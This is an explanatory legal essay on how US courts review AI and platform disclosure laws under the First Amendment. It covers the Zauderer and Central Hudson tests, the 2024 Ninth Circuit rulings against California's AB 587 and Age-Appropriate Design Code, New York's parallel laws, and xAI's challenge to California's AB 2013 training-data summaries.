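# Which AI Safety Rules Survive in Court

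## How courts review a rule on AI

Governments regulate artificial intelligence mainly by placing legal duties on the companies that build or deploy it. Several American states now require AI developers to publish information about their models, and the European Union imposes a wider set of duties through its AI Act and the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. Some companies have sued. In Europe, a company can ask the EU courts to annul an act of an EU institution. In the United States, a company usually asks a federal judge to stop a state official from enforcing the law, and usually relies on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

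An AI safety rule can be challenged on free-speech grounds. The First Amendment protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak, and outside commerce courts generally disfavor any law that compels speech, as Congressional Digest's *Regulating Commercial Speech* (2026) explains. A law that makes a company publish a report compels speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, therefore conclude that AI transparency laws trigger First Amendment review, and that the outcome can depend on how strict a test the judge chooses.

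Federal cases begin before a single judge in a district court. The losing side can appeal to the regional court of appeals, called a circuit. The side that loses there can ask the Supreme Court to take the case, but the Court seldom agrees. A circuit's reading of the Constitution binds only the district courts in its own region. California is in the Ninth Circuit, New York in the Second and Illinois in the Seventh, so courts can review similar AI laws in those states under different precedents.

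### What the rules demand

AI safety laws ask for quite different things, and the legal argument changes with the demand.

| Duty | An AI example | What the parties tend to fight over |
|---|---|---|
| Publish facts | Post a summary of the training data | Whether the facts concern the product, and whether anyone disputes them |
| Publish judgments about risk | Assess in public whether a model could cause a catastrophe | Whether the state may make a company voice an opinion |
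| Report to an agency | Send a state office an account of a safety incident | Whether the report becomes public; trade secrets |
| Show a notice | Tell users that they are talking to a machine | The wording, the size and the speaker's own message |
| Refuse or alter outputs | Block requests for fake nude images of real people | Whether the outputs are protected speech, and whose |
| Submit to an audit | Let an outside firm inspect safety practices | Confidentiality, and what the auditor publishes |
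| Withhold a model | Delay a release until tests show a low risk | Whether releasing a model is conduct or expression |

A single statute often combines several of these. For example, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks, which contain both facts about company procedures and judgments about danger.

Audit duties and release bans regulate what a company does more than what it says. The Congressional Research Service notes that a regulation of conduct may face only rational basis review, under which a judge asks whether the rule is a rational way to address the problem. The Supreme Court has not often upheld a law against a speech challenge on that basis, and the line between conduct and speech is hard to draw, especially for a product that generates text.

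Rules on AI outputs come closer to regulating speech. *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies remove or rank posts. The U.S. Supreme Court majority treated a platform's selection and arrangement of other people's posts as expression by the platform. The Court did not decide whether a developer makes a comparable editorial choice when it trains a model to refuse certain requests.

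A rule that makes companies report to an agency rather than to the public can still raise a speech problem. Oregon requires drug companies to explain certain price increases to a state department, which posts the explanations online unless an official finds that the public interest weighs against it. The Ninth Circuit upheld the law. Morgan (2026), a critic of the law from a legal group that backs business challenges to regulation, says in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* that the law forces firms to explain their pricing to competitors. The AI company xAI filed a brief supporting the drug makers. According to Morgan, xAI argues that a win for Oregon would let a state demand any information it thinks consumers might find interesting. In June 2026 the Supreme Court asked the federal government whether it should hear the case, according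 to Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*.

### Who can sue, and over how much of the law

A plaintiff needs a concrete stake, which means the law must apply to it or its members and there must be a real prospect of enforcement. It can sue before being fined. xAI sued California in its own name. Trade associations bring many of the other cases. NetChoice, whose members include Facebook and YouTube, sued Florida and Texas, and the Chamber of Commerce sued California over climate reporting.

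The plaintiff also chooses how broadly to attack the law. In an as-applied challenge, it argues that the law is unconstitutional when enforced against its own product or statements. In a facial challenge, it attacks the law in general. The choice affects the remedy, because a plaintiff that wants relief for companies outside the case must meet the facial standard for that relief.

Facial challenges are hard to win. For most constitutional claims, the challenger must show that "no set of circumstances exists" in which the law would be valid, or that the law lacks a plainly legitimate sweep. The U.S. Supreme Court relaxes this standard for speech claims because an overbroad law can silence people who never come to court. Under *Moody*, a speech plaintiff must show that the law's unconstitutional applications "substantially outweigh" its constitutional ones.

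*Moody* shows how much work this involves. The parties had argued almost entirely about Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, but the justices asked whether the two laws also covered direct messages, Gmail's spam filter, customer reviews on Etsy, and payments between friends on Venmo. A court has to establish everything a law covers, decide which applications violate the First Amendment, and then compare those with the rest. Neither appeals court had done this, so the Supreme Court vacated both decisions, including the one that had favored the platforms.

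*Moody* does more to help a state defend an AI law when the law is broad. A statute that reaches every "AI system" may apply to chatbots, hiring tools and hospital image classifiers, so a plaintiff whose argument holds for chatbots has proved only part of its case. A law that covers a handful of companies and one kind of model has far fewer applications for a court to consider.

### Why an injunction is not a verdict

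Companies rarely want to comply for years while a case runs, so they ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks enforcement in the meantime. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a plaintiff must show four things:

1. Its legal claims will probably win when the court decides them in full, or "on the merits".
2. Unless the court steps in now, it will probably suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later ruling could not undo.
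3. Enforcing the law in the meantime would hurt the plaintiff more than blocking it would hurt the state.
4. Blocking the law would be good for the public.

In speech cases the first factor usually carries the rest, because courts regard even a short loss of First Amendment freedom as irreparable.

When a court finds that a challenger is "likely to succeed," it is predicting the outcome from limited evidence. In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), usually called *NIFLA*, the U.S. Supreme Court found both of California's notices for pregnancy centers likely unconstitutional. In a footnote on one of them, it left open the possibility that California would later gather enough evidence to justify it. A law in that position is blocked for now as "likely unconstitutional," but no court has struck it down.

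A refusal to block a law deserves the same caution. In March 2026 a judge declined to block California's training-data law but said xAI might still win its case. By contrast, a plaintiff who loses on a motion to dismiss usually cannot continue the claim in that court, because the judge has assumed the plaintiff's factual claims are true and still found that they would not amount to a violation. X Corp. lost to New York on such a motion in August 2026.

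Partial injunctions also raise the question of severability, which is whether the rest of a law can stand once a court blocks one part. California's SB 253 requires large companies to report their greenhouse-gas emissions. In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit found one part of the law likely unconstitutional and sent the case back to the trial judge for a decision on severability. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) points out that if the judge finds the parts cannot be separated, the emissions reporting that the appeals court had just allowed could be blocked too.

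### Three tests for compelled speech

By default, courts apply strict scrutiny to a law that targets speech for its content. They presume the law is unconstitutional, and the government must prove it "narrowly tailored to serve compelling state interests", a formula the justices took in *NIFLA* from *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015). Narrow tailoring means, roughly, that no less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. Laws rarely pass this test. A law that compels a person to deliver a particular message also counts as content regulation, because it changes what the person would have said.

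Commercial speech gets less protection. Its core is speech that proposes a commercial transaction, such as an advertisement. Courts also consider whether the speech refers to a product and whether the speaker has an economic motive, and they disagree about what besides advertising counts as commercial speech.

The middle test comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corp. v. Public Service Commission* (1980), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a New York ban on advertising by electric companies to promote electricity use. The state's utility regulator had imposed the ban during the oil embargo of the 1970s and kept it after the shortage eased. To restrict commercial speech that concerns a lawful activity and does not mislead, the government needs a substantial interest, and the rule must directly advance that interest and be "not more extensive than is necessary to serve that interest".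 *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989) softened the last requirement, which now requires a reasonable fit between means and end rather than the least restrictive means.

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, a lawyer, ran a newspaper advertisement offering to represent women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. It promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. Ohio disciplined him for that omission, and also for giving legal advice and printing a drawing of the device. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the discipline for the advice and the drawing, which were accurate, and applied *Central Hudson* to the ban on illustrations. It upheld the discipline for the omission under an easier standard, because Ohio had required only "purely factual and uncontroversial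 information" about the terms of the service, and a commercial speaker's interest in withholding a fact is "minimal". A disclosure requirement passes this test if it is reasonably related to the state's interest in preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. The state does not have to choose the least restrictive means or address every part of a problem at once.

The Second Circuit once compared *Zauderer* review to the lenient rational basis test, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2025) recounts with disapproval, but governments still lose under it. One of the *NIFLA* notices truthfully told visitors that a center had no medical license. The U.S. Supreme Court found that the notice would probably fail even *Zauderer* because California had shown no real confusion that it would cure and had imposed a government script on a "curiously narrow" group of speakers. Laws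 aimed at a few large AI developers may face the same objection to narrowness. In *American Beverage Assn. v. City & County of San Francisco* (2019), the Ninth Circuit likewise found that the city's required warning on drink advertisements was likely an unjustified or unduly burdensome disclosure.

### The disputes over *Zauderer*

The other *NIFLA* notice told patients of licensed centers that California offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services instead of the clinic's own, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Before 2018, many lawyers had read "uncontroversial" as a near-synonym for "accurate". After *NIFLA*, a company could concede that a required statement was accurate and still object that its subject was controversial. The justices tried to limit the ruling's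 reach by saying that they did not question long-accepted health and safety warnings, or purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. Warnings about advanced AI have no such history of acceptance.

Lower courts have since disagreed about what counts as controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a local rule that made phone retailers warn customers about radiation exposure, reasoning that it did not force them to take sides in a heated political controversy. Later rulings found cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, controversial because scientists disagreed about the risk.

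In the New York ruling against X Corp., Judge John Cronan used a third way to decide whether a required disclosure is controversial. New York makes social media companies report whether their terms of service define categories such as hate speech, and how. The Ninth Circuit had blocked a nearly identical California law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). Cronan compared the New York requirement to calorie counts on menus, because a restaurant chooses what to serve but the calories are a fact. Arnold & Porter's *S.D.N.Y. Upholds New York’s Social Media Content Moderation Disclosure Law* (2026) quotes his reasoning that X's policies might be controversial, but "the fact that they are what they are is not". So a judge may look for controversy in the subject, in the science or in the accuracy of the statement itself, and courts could rule differently on AI disclosures under each approach.

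Judges also disagree about whether *Zauderer* covers anything besides misleading advertising. On the narrow view, the government may compel a disclosure only where it could otherwise have banned the speech as deceptive. Judge Janice Rogers Brown took that position in a 2014 dissent about meat labels, which the Washington Legal Foundation (2025) quotes with approval. The holding in *Zauderer* gives her some support because it refers to "preventing deception of consumers". On the broad view, which follows the reasoning behind that holding, a seller has little constitutional interest in hiding a fact, whatever the state's reason for wanting it published. Courts have accordingly applied *Zauderer* to cigarette warnings, country-of-origin labels on meat and required explanations of share buybacks. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe the narrow view as a minority position. It still matters a good deal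 for AI safety, because laws about catastrophic risk aim to prevent accidents and attacks, and few of them rest on the claim that developers' advertisements mislead.

Some judges avoid the dispute by applying *Central Hudson* first and upholding the law if it passes that test. The Ninth Circuit did this for emissions figures in November 2026 and left the scope of *Zauderer* open.

### Other grounds of challenge

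Companies usually add further claims to the speech claim, and each has its own logic.

- **Vagueness.** The constitutional guarantee of due process forbids a penalty under a law so unclear that an ordinary person cannot tell what it requires, or that officials can enforce at whim. Even in *Zauderer*, the justices warned that disbarment under Ohio's loosely stated disclosure rules might raise due process concerns.
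- **Taking of trade secrets.** The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Trade secrets can count as property, as the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), so a duty to publish them may amount to a taking.
- **Preemption.** Valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. The business groups in the climate case invoked the federal Clean Air Act, and X Corp. invoked Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from much liability for what their users post.
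- **Dormant Commerce Clause.** The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against that trade or burden it unduly. A company might argue that one state's AI law in effect dictates how it builds models for the whole country.

Challenges to federal agencies often rest instead on the Administrative Procedure Act, under which a court can set aside an agency action that is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's legal powers or skips a required procedure.

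### Two rules put through the tests

Suppose a state writes two rules for AI developers. One requires each developer to state the size of its training data, within a broad range, and the other requires it to state how dangerous its model is.

A judge first has to decide whether each statement is commercial speech. The size of the data is a fact about the company's own product, and a buyer could use it to compare models. It resembles the disclosures of companies' own emissions, which the Ninth Circuit treated as commercial speech because they were factual and bore on investors' decisions. A danger rating looks more like the climate-risk disclosures required by SB 261. The court saw those as predictive judgments about uncertain events and value-laden views on a contested subject, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), and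 it applied strict scrutiny. The state could reasonably reply that warnings that a product may hurt people are among the oldest forms of commercial disclosure, and that a model's danger is much more closely tied to the product than the climate is to a retailer's finances. But in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit declined to treat compelled opinions about online risks to children as commercial speech.

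The size rule does well under *Zauderer* because a range is purely factual, easy to report and hard to dispute. But a judge might think disputes over copyright in training data make the subject controversial, and on the narrow view of *Zauderer*, the state would need some deception to correct. The danger rule probably fails at the threshold because there is no agreed unit of dangerousness, experts differ widely about the risk, and the answer is a forecast.

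Both rules are closer calls under *Central Hudson*. For the size rule, informing buyers is a substantial interest, and requiring a range burdens companies less than requiring an exact figure would. The state would still have to show that buyers gain something from knowing the size. In the climate case, the state had studies linking emissions reporting to cuts of about 7% to 8%, and a state defending the size rule would want similar evidence. For the danger rule, the state has a stronger interest in preventing a catastrophe, but it may have difficulty showing that a company's rating of itself prevents anything, when the state could test models and publish its own findings.

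Strict scrutiny would probably defeat both rules. Informing consumers is unlikely to count as a compelling interest, so the size rule might fail on that ground alone. Public safety is a stronger candidate, but the danger rule would probably still fail because the state has less restrictive alternatives, such as voluntary disclosure, state testing or direct regulation of the hazard. The Ninth Circuit relied on similar alternatives when it found SB 261 likely unconstitutional.

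The outcomes therefore differ mainly because of which test courts decide to apply to each rule. The rule with the more important purpose is more likely to face the test that few laws survive.

A state can narrow that gap by asking which safety tests a developer ran, when, and with what results. An answer such as "The model completed 12 of 40 test tasks" is a fact about something that happened. The state would lose some of that advantage if it prescribed a contested test and required the company to call the result "dangerous". Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators not to make businesses adopt the government's framing of a disputed issue.

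## Reports on harmful content: two California laws blocked in 2024

The advice to ask companies for facts and leave out contested opinions comes largely from two Ninth Circuit decisions, issued nineteen days apart in the summer of 2024. Each blocked part of a California law on online platforms. California did not write either law with AI developers in mind, but both required companies to report on harmful content, and AI companies now cite both rulings to argue against state disclosure rules. The same three judges heard both cases on the same day in July, and Judge Milan Smith wrote both opinions.

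### X Corp. and the definition of hate speech

California's AB 587, enacted in 2022, applied to social media companies with annual revenue of $100 million or more. It required them to post their terms of service and send the state attorney general a report twice a year. Each company had to report whether its terms defined five categories of content, and include any definitions: hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalization, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference. It also had to describe its policies on those categories and count the posts it had flagged in each, with figures for removals, views and successful appeals. A company that omitted or misstated material information risked a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day. The law did not require platforms to remove any of this content, and a platform with no policy on extremism could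 report that it had none.

In September 2023, X Corp., which owns X (formerly Twitter), sued to block the law. Judge William Shubb refused to block it that December. He conceded that the reports did "not so easily fit the traditional definition of commercial speech", since they were not advertisements and companies had no economic reason to write them. But he applied *Zauderer*, the lenient test for factual disclosures, because the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits had used it for disclosure requirements in the Texas and Florida social media laws. He found that the California law easily met that test because a company only had to identify its existing policies, and a report could deal with a controversial subject without being controversial itself.

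In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit faulted the district judge for assuming that the reports required by AB 587 were commercial speech. The circuit had previously treated some speech besides advertising as commercial, such as contract negotiations and warnings about retail products, but all of it informed customers about the terms of a transaction. The AB 587 reports also conveyed a company's view on whether certain kinds of speech should be defined and forbidden. The judges wrote that a platform's existing terms and moderation policies "may be commercial speech", but that its opinions about those policies and its reasons for them are different. As one example, they said a report might reveal whether a platform counted posts about election fraud as misinformation.

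California replied that this was only a transparency measure about a product. The judges asked, "transparency into what?" They imagined a law requiring a social media company to disclose its managers' political affiliations. Some users might well choose a platform on that basis, but the judges thought it would be wrong to call the disclosure commercial and review it leniently.

One step in this reasoning is weak because AB 587 required a definition of hate speech only if the company's terms already contained one. Much of what the court called an opinion was therefore also an existing policy. The judges called this point "immaterial or at least non-dispositive" in a footnote.

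Because the judges treated the reports as non-commercial speech, they applied strict scrutiny, and California did not argue that the law could survive it. The judges suggested narrower rules that would require a company to disclose whether it moderated certain categories without defining them, or to publish a sample of removed posts without explaining the removals. But they said they were not deciding whether those rules would be constitutional.

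Sokhansanj and Arnold read the opinion as suggesting that a state may still require platforms to disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies. That is a fair reading of its tone, but the court did not rule on the point. X's appeal did not challenge the duty to post terms of service, and the judges expressly left open the parts of the report that did not mention the listed categories.

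The parties settled before any trial. According to law professor Goldman's critical account of the statute, *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*, California paid X $345,576 in costs and X dropped its challenge to the rest of the law. Courthouse News reported that the agreement declared that the three blocked provisions violate the First Amendment "facially and as applied to plaintiff". The trial court entered final judgment in March 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Those provisions are now permanently unenforceable, but because the state gave them up by agreement, the precedent that AI companies cite is still the 2024 opinion, which predicted the likely outcome early in the case. Platforms must still post their terms, report changes twice a year and describe how they enforce them, according to the Washington Examiner's *California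 social media law that drew X ire is partially dismissed*.

### NetChoice and the duty to "opine"

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, also from 2022, covers online services that people under eighteen are likely to use. Before offering a new feature, a business had to write a "data protection impact assessment" identifying any risk of "material detriment to children" from its handling of data. The assessment had to address eight matters, including whether the design could expose children to harmful or potentially harmful content, whether the algorithms could harm them, and whether the service used features that prolong use. The business then had to adopt a plan, with a timetable, to reduce each risk. Penalties could reach $2,500 per child, or $7,500 for intentional violations.

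NetChoice won an injunction against the whole law in 2023. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit kept the block on the assessments and mitigation plans, which it found likely unconstitutional, and lifted most of the rest of the injunction.

California argued that the assessments could not raise a speech problem because businesses gave them to the attorney general confidentially, on written request, and the public would not see them. The judges replied that the state had cited no authority for exempting confidential reports. They relied on *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court applied the First Amendment to California's demand that charities disclose their major donors to the state. Later in the analysis, confidentiality carried some weight because it reduced the burden on businesses, but it also made the reports less useful for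 informing the public. Sending reports only to an agency therefore protects an AI law less than its drafters might hope, at least if the reports contain opinions.

California argued that a company could estimate children's exposure to harmful material without taking a view on what was harmful. The judges tested this argument with the state's own example, a student who researches eating disorders for school and is then shown more material about them. To decide whether that is a risk, the company must first decide which material about eating disorders harms children. The law would then require it to act on that decision, perhaps by removing the material. The judges applied strict scrutiny because the law compelled speech on controversial issues and turned companies into censors for the state.

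It likely failed that test because California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary content filters, educating parents and enforcing existing criminal law. The state could also have required disclosures about data practices and product design that did not mention harmful content.

Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*, wrote that the ruling gutted key parts of the law, while the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom and Attorney General Bonta on appellate court decision* (2024) emphasized that NetChoice had failed to show that most of the law was likely unconstitutional. The court sent the provisions on default privacy settings, age estimation and the use of children's data back to the trial judge without finding them valid, because nobody had examined how they applied across all the businesses the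 law covers.

### The design code after 2024

NetChoice then argued more broadly that the definition of a covered business depended on content, since one sign that children are likely to use a service is that it features cartoons, celebrities or other things that appeal to them. The trial judge agreed and blocked the entire law again.

In March 2026 the same three Ninth Circuit judges reversed most of that order in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). The law could cover a business simply because many children used its service, whatever it published. California had offered Lyft, Venmo and Peloton as examples, and NetChoice had not shown how the law would affect such services. NetChoice therefore had not met the demanding standard for a facial challenge, and it lost its injunction against the age-estimation rule for the same reason.

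The judges kept the block on four limits on the use of children's data and on a ban on manipulative interface designs ("dark patterns"). Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) counts these among the law's most consequential provisions. The judges found them too vague because they depended on phrases such as "materially detrimental" and "best interests of children". California offered extreme examples, such as using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser, but the judges were more troubled by "sleep loss, distraction, or hurt feelings", because a company with millions of users could not tell whether one child's lost sleep would count.

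The assessment duty remains blocked. Blocking it also removed a 90-day period in which businesses could correct violations without penalty, because the law tied that period to the assessments. The judges returned the severability question to the trial court, which must decide whether the legislature would have passed the rest of the law without the grace period.

### New York's version

New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act requires social media companies to disclose how they monitor the same five categories that AB 587 originally listed. X sued in June 2025, arguing that the law would fail as California's had. The sponsors replied that X was trying to avoid disclosing straightforward information (Hetzner, 2025). X also argued that the law exposed it to lawsuits and large fines unless it disclosed "highly sensitive and controversial speech" (Stempel, 2026). Judge John Cronan dismissed the case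 on August 26, 2026. Much like Shubb in California, he reasoned that what a policy contains is a matter of fact, even if the policy is controversial.

The Second Circuit, which hears appeals from Cronan's court, had already leaned away from the Ninth Circuit's approach. In 2025 it considered another New York law, which requires social networks to post a policy on "hateful conduct". The legal blogger Eugene Volokh and the video site Rumble had sued, and a trial judge had blocked the law because he thought it forced networks to speak about a category that the legislature had defined (Mann and Polster, 2026). Over one dissent, the appeals judges said that the law would pass under *Zauderer* if it let companies use their own definitions, and they asked New York's highest court how to read it. That court answered in June 2026 that companies need not adopt the state's definition, according to Bloomberg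 Law's *New York Online Hate Speech Law Clears First Amendment Hurdle* (2026). The Second and Ninth Circuits may therefore be heading toward different rules for the same kind of disclosure.

### Was the problem the report or its subject?

On a narrow reading of the two 2024 decisions, the laws failed because the reports concerned other people's lawful speech. The *NetChoice* opinion gives this reading a good deal of support. The judges contrasted the design code with California's general privacy law, which requires large data businesses to report how many requests they receive to delete or correct personal data. They called that information purely factual. They also said that requiring companies to measure and report certain other risks "might not create a problem", but objected that this report concerned "the risk that children will be exposed to disfavored speech online". Two groups that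 disagree about the design code read the ruling in similar ways. *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Portion of California AADC* (2024), from EPIC, a privacy group that supported the law, attributes the defect to the duty to evaluate harmful content. The ACLU (2024), which welcomed the ruling, added that privacy protections unrelated to content often do not violate the Constitution.

The narrow reading also explains the AB 587 ruling better than a simple distinction between facts and opinions does. The number of posts a platform flagged as hate speech is a fact about what its staff and software did, but the court also blocked the requirement to report it, because the count depended on the state's list of contested categories.

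But parts of both opinions apply beyond content moderation. Compelled speech on controversial issues was a separate ground from censorship in *NetChoice*, and the example of the managers' politics in *X Corp.* has nothing to do with users' posts. The Ninth Circuit has since taken this broader approach in its ruling on California's climate-disclosure laws. It applied strict scrutiny to companies' forecasts of their own financial risk, which don't involve anyone else's speech. In that circuit, a state can no longer save a law that requires companies to state opinions just by showing that the opinions have nothing to do with content moderation.

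Critics of AB 587 go further and treat the reporting itself as pressure to censor. AEI, a free-market think tank, quotes the technology writer Mike Masnick, who called transparency a "weapon" for pushing platforms to moderate what California dislikes. The Ninth Circuit considered the public backlash the reports might cause but gave no weight to what legislators had intended. Digital-rights groups were divided. EFF's *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2024) supported X, while EPIC's *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center as Amicus Curiae* (2024) supported California. In the design-code case, the Institute for Law, Innovation & Technology argued that impact assessments are common and that blocking this one would threaten the others. The judges thought the others were too different to be threatened by the ruling.

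Sokhansanj and Arnold offer another explanation. They suspect that judges distrust disclosures that make a company's product look harmful and are easier on those that explain how it works. This fits the design code well but AB 587 less well, since a definition of harassment does not make a platform look dangerous.

The better distinction may be whether the company has already formed the view the state wants to see. By that test, Shubb and Cronan have the stronger argument about moderation policies, because a platform that has written a definition of hate speech and enforces it against its users loses little by reporting it. The design code, by contrast, made a business form a new judgment about what harms children and then act on it. A rule requiring AI developers to file the safety policies they already follow would resemble New York's law, while one requiring them to assess whether a chatbot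 might show children harmful material would come very close to the provision the Ninth Circuit blocked.

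## Training-data summaries: xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 requires AI developers to describe how they have already chosen and prepared a model's training data, so it avoids most of what troubled the Ninth Circuit about the two platform laws. But xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok, considers its choice of data a trade secret. The company, now called SpaceXAI, sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law's first deadline. A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026, and xAI appealed.

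### What the law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024. It covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, and it requires each developer to post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its own website. The summary must cover twelve topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces from the court's order:

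1. The sources or owners of the datasets
2. How the datasets further the system's intended purpose
3. The number of data points, which the developer may give as a range or an estimate
4. The types of data points
5. Whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. Whether they include personal information
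8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. Whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and for what purpose
10. When the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues
11. When the developer first used the datasets
12. Whether the system relies on synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated

Most of these topics require a number, a date, or a yes or no. Topics 2 and 9 require a reason, and xAI has focused on them in particular.

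The law covers free and paid systems released to Californians since January 1, 2022. Developers must post a summary before each new release or substantial update, including one made by retraining. The law has no size threshold and no general exemption for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). It exempts systems used only for security and integrity, systems used only to operate aircraft, and defense or national security systems that only a federal entity can use.

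AB 2013 contains no penalty of its own. A legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, and the state Justice Department has asked for money to do so. But as of January, the attorney general had issued no guidance on how detailed a "high-level summary" must be (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). xAI later complained to the judge that the state would not say whether it planned to enforce the law (Weld, 2026, *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law*).

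Developers' summaries have so far been general. OpenAI's lists public material, partner data, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives a starting date of around 2018. Anthropic has also posted a summary. xAI posted its own on December 30, 2025, the day after it sued. According to Popular AI, xAI's summary names broad categories such as public internet data and third-party material.

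### Commercial speech and the Oregon drug-price case

Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request for a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. AB 2013 makes companies speak directly to the public, so Ninth Circuit precedent required strict scrutiny unless the summaries were commercial speech.

The summaries do not look like advertisements, so Bernal relied on *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, an August 2025 Ninth Circuit decision about Oregon's drug-price law. According to PYMNTS's summary of a Reuters report, the law requires drug companies to report revenue and pricing data for drugs that cost more than $100 a month or have had steep price increases. The state's rules, as quoted by Morgan, also require a narrative explanation of "all major financial and nonfinancial factors" behind an increase. PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, sued in 2019 and won before a trial judge. The Ninth Circuit panel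 reversed that judgment, with Judge Carlos Bea dissenting in part (Koh, 2025).

The *Stolfi* majority reasoned that the usual definition of commercial speech, speech that proposes a transaction, grew out of cases about voluntary advertising and poorly fits a report that a company writes only because the law requires it. The majority instead asked whether the report informs people about an actual or potential transaction. Drug-price reports did, because they conveyed "product-specific economic information" about drugs on the market.

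Bernal applied the same reasoning to AI, saying that the summaries give the public information for choosing between xAI's model and its competitors. His example was a consumer who wants to know whether a developer used certain medical or scientific data, so they can judge whether the model is reliable enough for their purposes.

*Stolfi* strongly supports that conclusion as to the content of the disclosures. Oregon requires a company to explain why it made a business decision, which is more intrusive than asking how many data points it used. If an explanation of pricing motives is commercial speech, a list of data sources and the reasons for cleaning the data under topic 9 should be too.

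*Stolfi* is less helpful to California on who receives the information, because Oregon's drug companies report to a state agency, while AB 2013 makes developers publish the summaries themselves. xAI argues on appeal that this makes *Stolfi* the wrong precedent. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief for California with 28 other groups and scholars, replied that Bernal had cited *Stolfi* only for its account of commercial speech, which does not depend on the recipient. The nonprofit's argument is stronger, because the recipient helps determine which test applies by default, and a court no longer uses that default once it finds that the speech is commercial.

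xAI also hurt its own argument. In March 2026 it urged the Supreme Court to take the drug companies' appeal, in xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026). There it complained that under *Stolfi* it does not matter whether a company is communicating with the public, a government body or a consumer. It also told the justices that Bernal had "felt bound" by the decision.

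### Was the law really about bias?

xAI's other route to strict scrutiny was to argue that California wanted to influence what AI models say. The company quoted a reference to data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases" and said the law put indirect pressure on its models' viewpoints. Bernal answered that the phrase came from the California Labor Federation, a supporter of the bill, and that nothing in the text attempted to steer a model's outputs. Some people may choose a model for its politics, he wrote, but that is only one of many uses for the information.

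He was right about the text, but the official record does mention bias. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites a Senate analysis that listed identifying and mitigating biases among the benefits of disclosure. The group argues that the word has a technical meaning here, as when a traffic model trained only on weekday commutes makes wrong predictions for weekends. xAI treats the selection of data as an editorial judgment. For a chatbot that answers political questions, bias as statistical error and bias as viewpoint overlap more than either side admits. Still, AB 2013 does not require developers to say whether their data is biased, or to do anything further once they have made their disclosures. The platform laws were more closely connected to censorship, since one of them required companies to reduce the risks they reported.

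### Why xAI had only a "distinct possibility" of winning

Bernal wrote that he might be inclined to find that the summaries met the *Zauderer* standard. But he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertisements, and AB 2013 is even further from that setting.

That choice is open to question. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley*, the 2019 case about phone radiation, the Ninth Circuit held that *Zauderer* also covers disclosures that do not correct a deception. District judges in California must follow circuit precedent unless the Supreme Court has superseded it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology make this one of their main arguments on appeal. The choice did not affect the outcome in March, because California won under the harder test.

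Under *Central Hudson*, the dispute was mainly about whether the summaries would be useful to consumers. xAI argued that they would have no value. Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use them. But he added that later evidence might show that they do little to help people make important decisions, and consumer curiosity alone usually does not count as a substantial interest. The evidence might also show that California had required more disclosure than it needed. He concluded that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but not the likelihood it needed for an injunction.

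Bernal found the record too thin to decide whether the law was well tailored, and he counted that against xAI. Arguably he should have counted it against California, because the government must justify its law under *Central Hudson*, and the Supreme Court said in *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006) that the burdens at the preliminary-injunction stage follow the burdens at trial.

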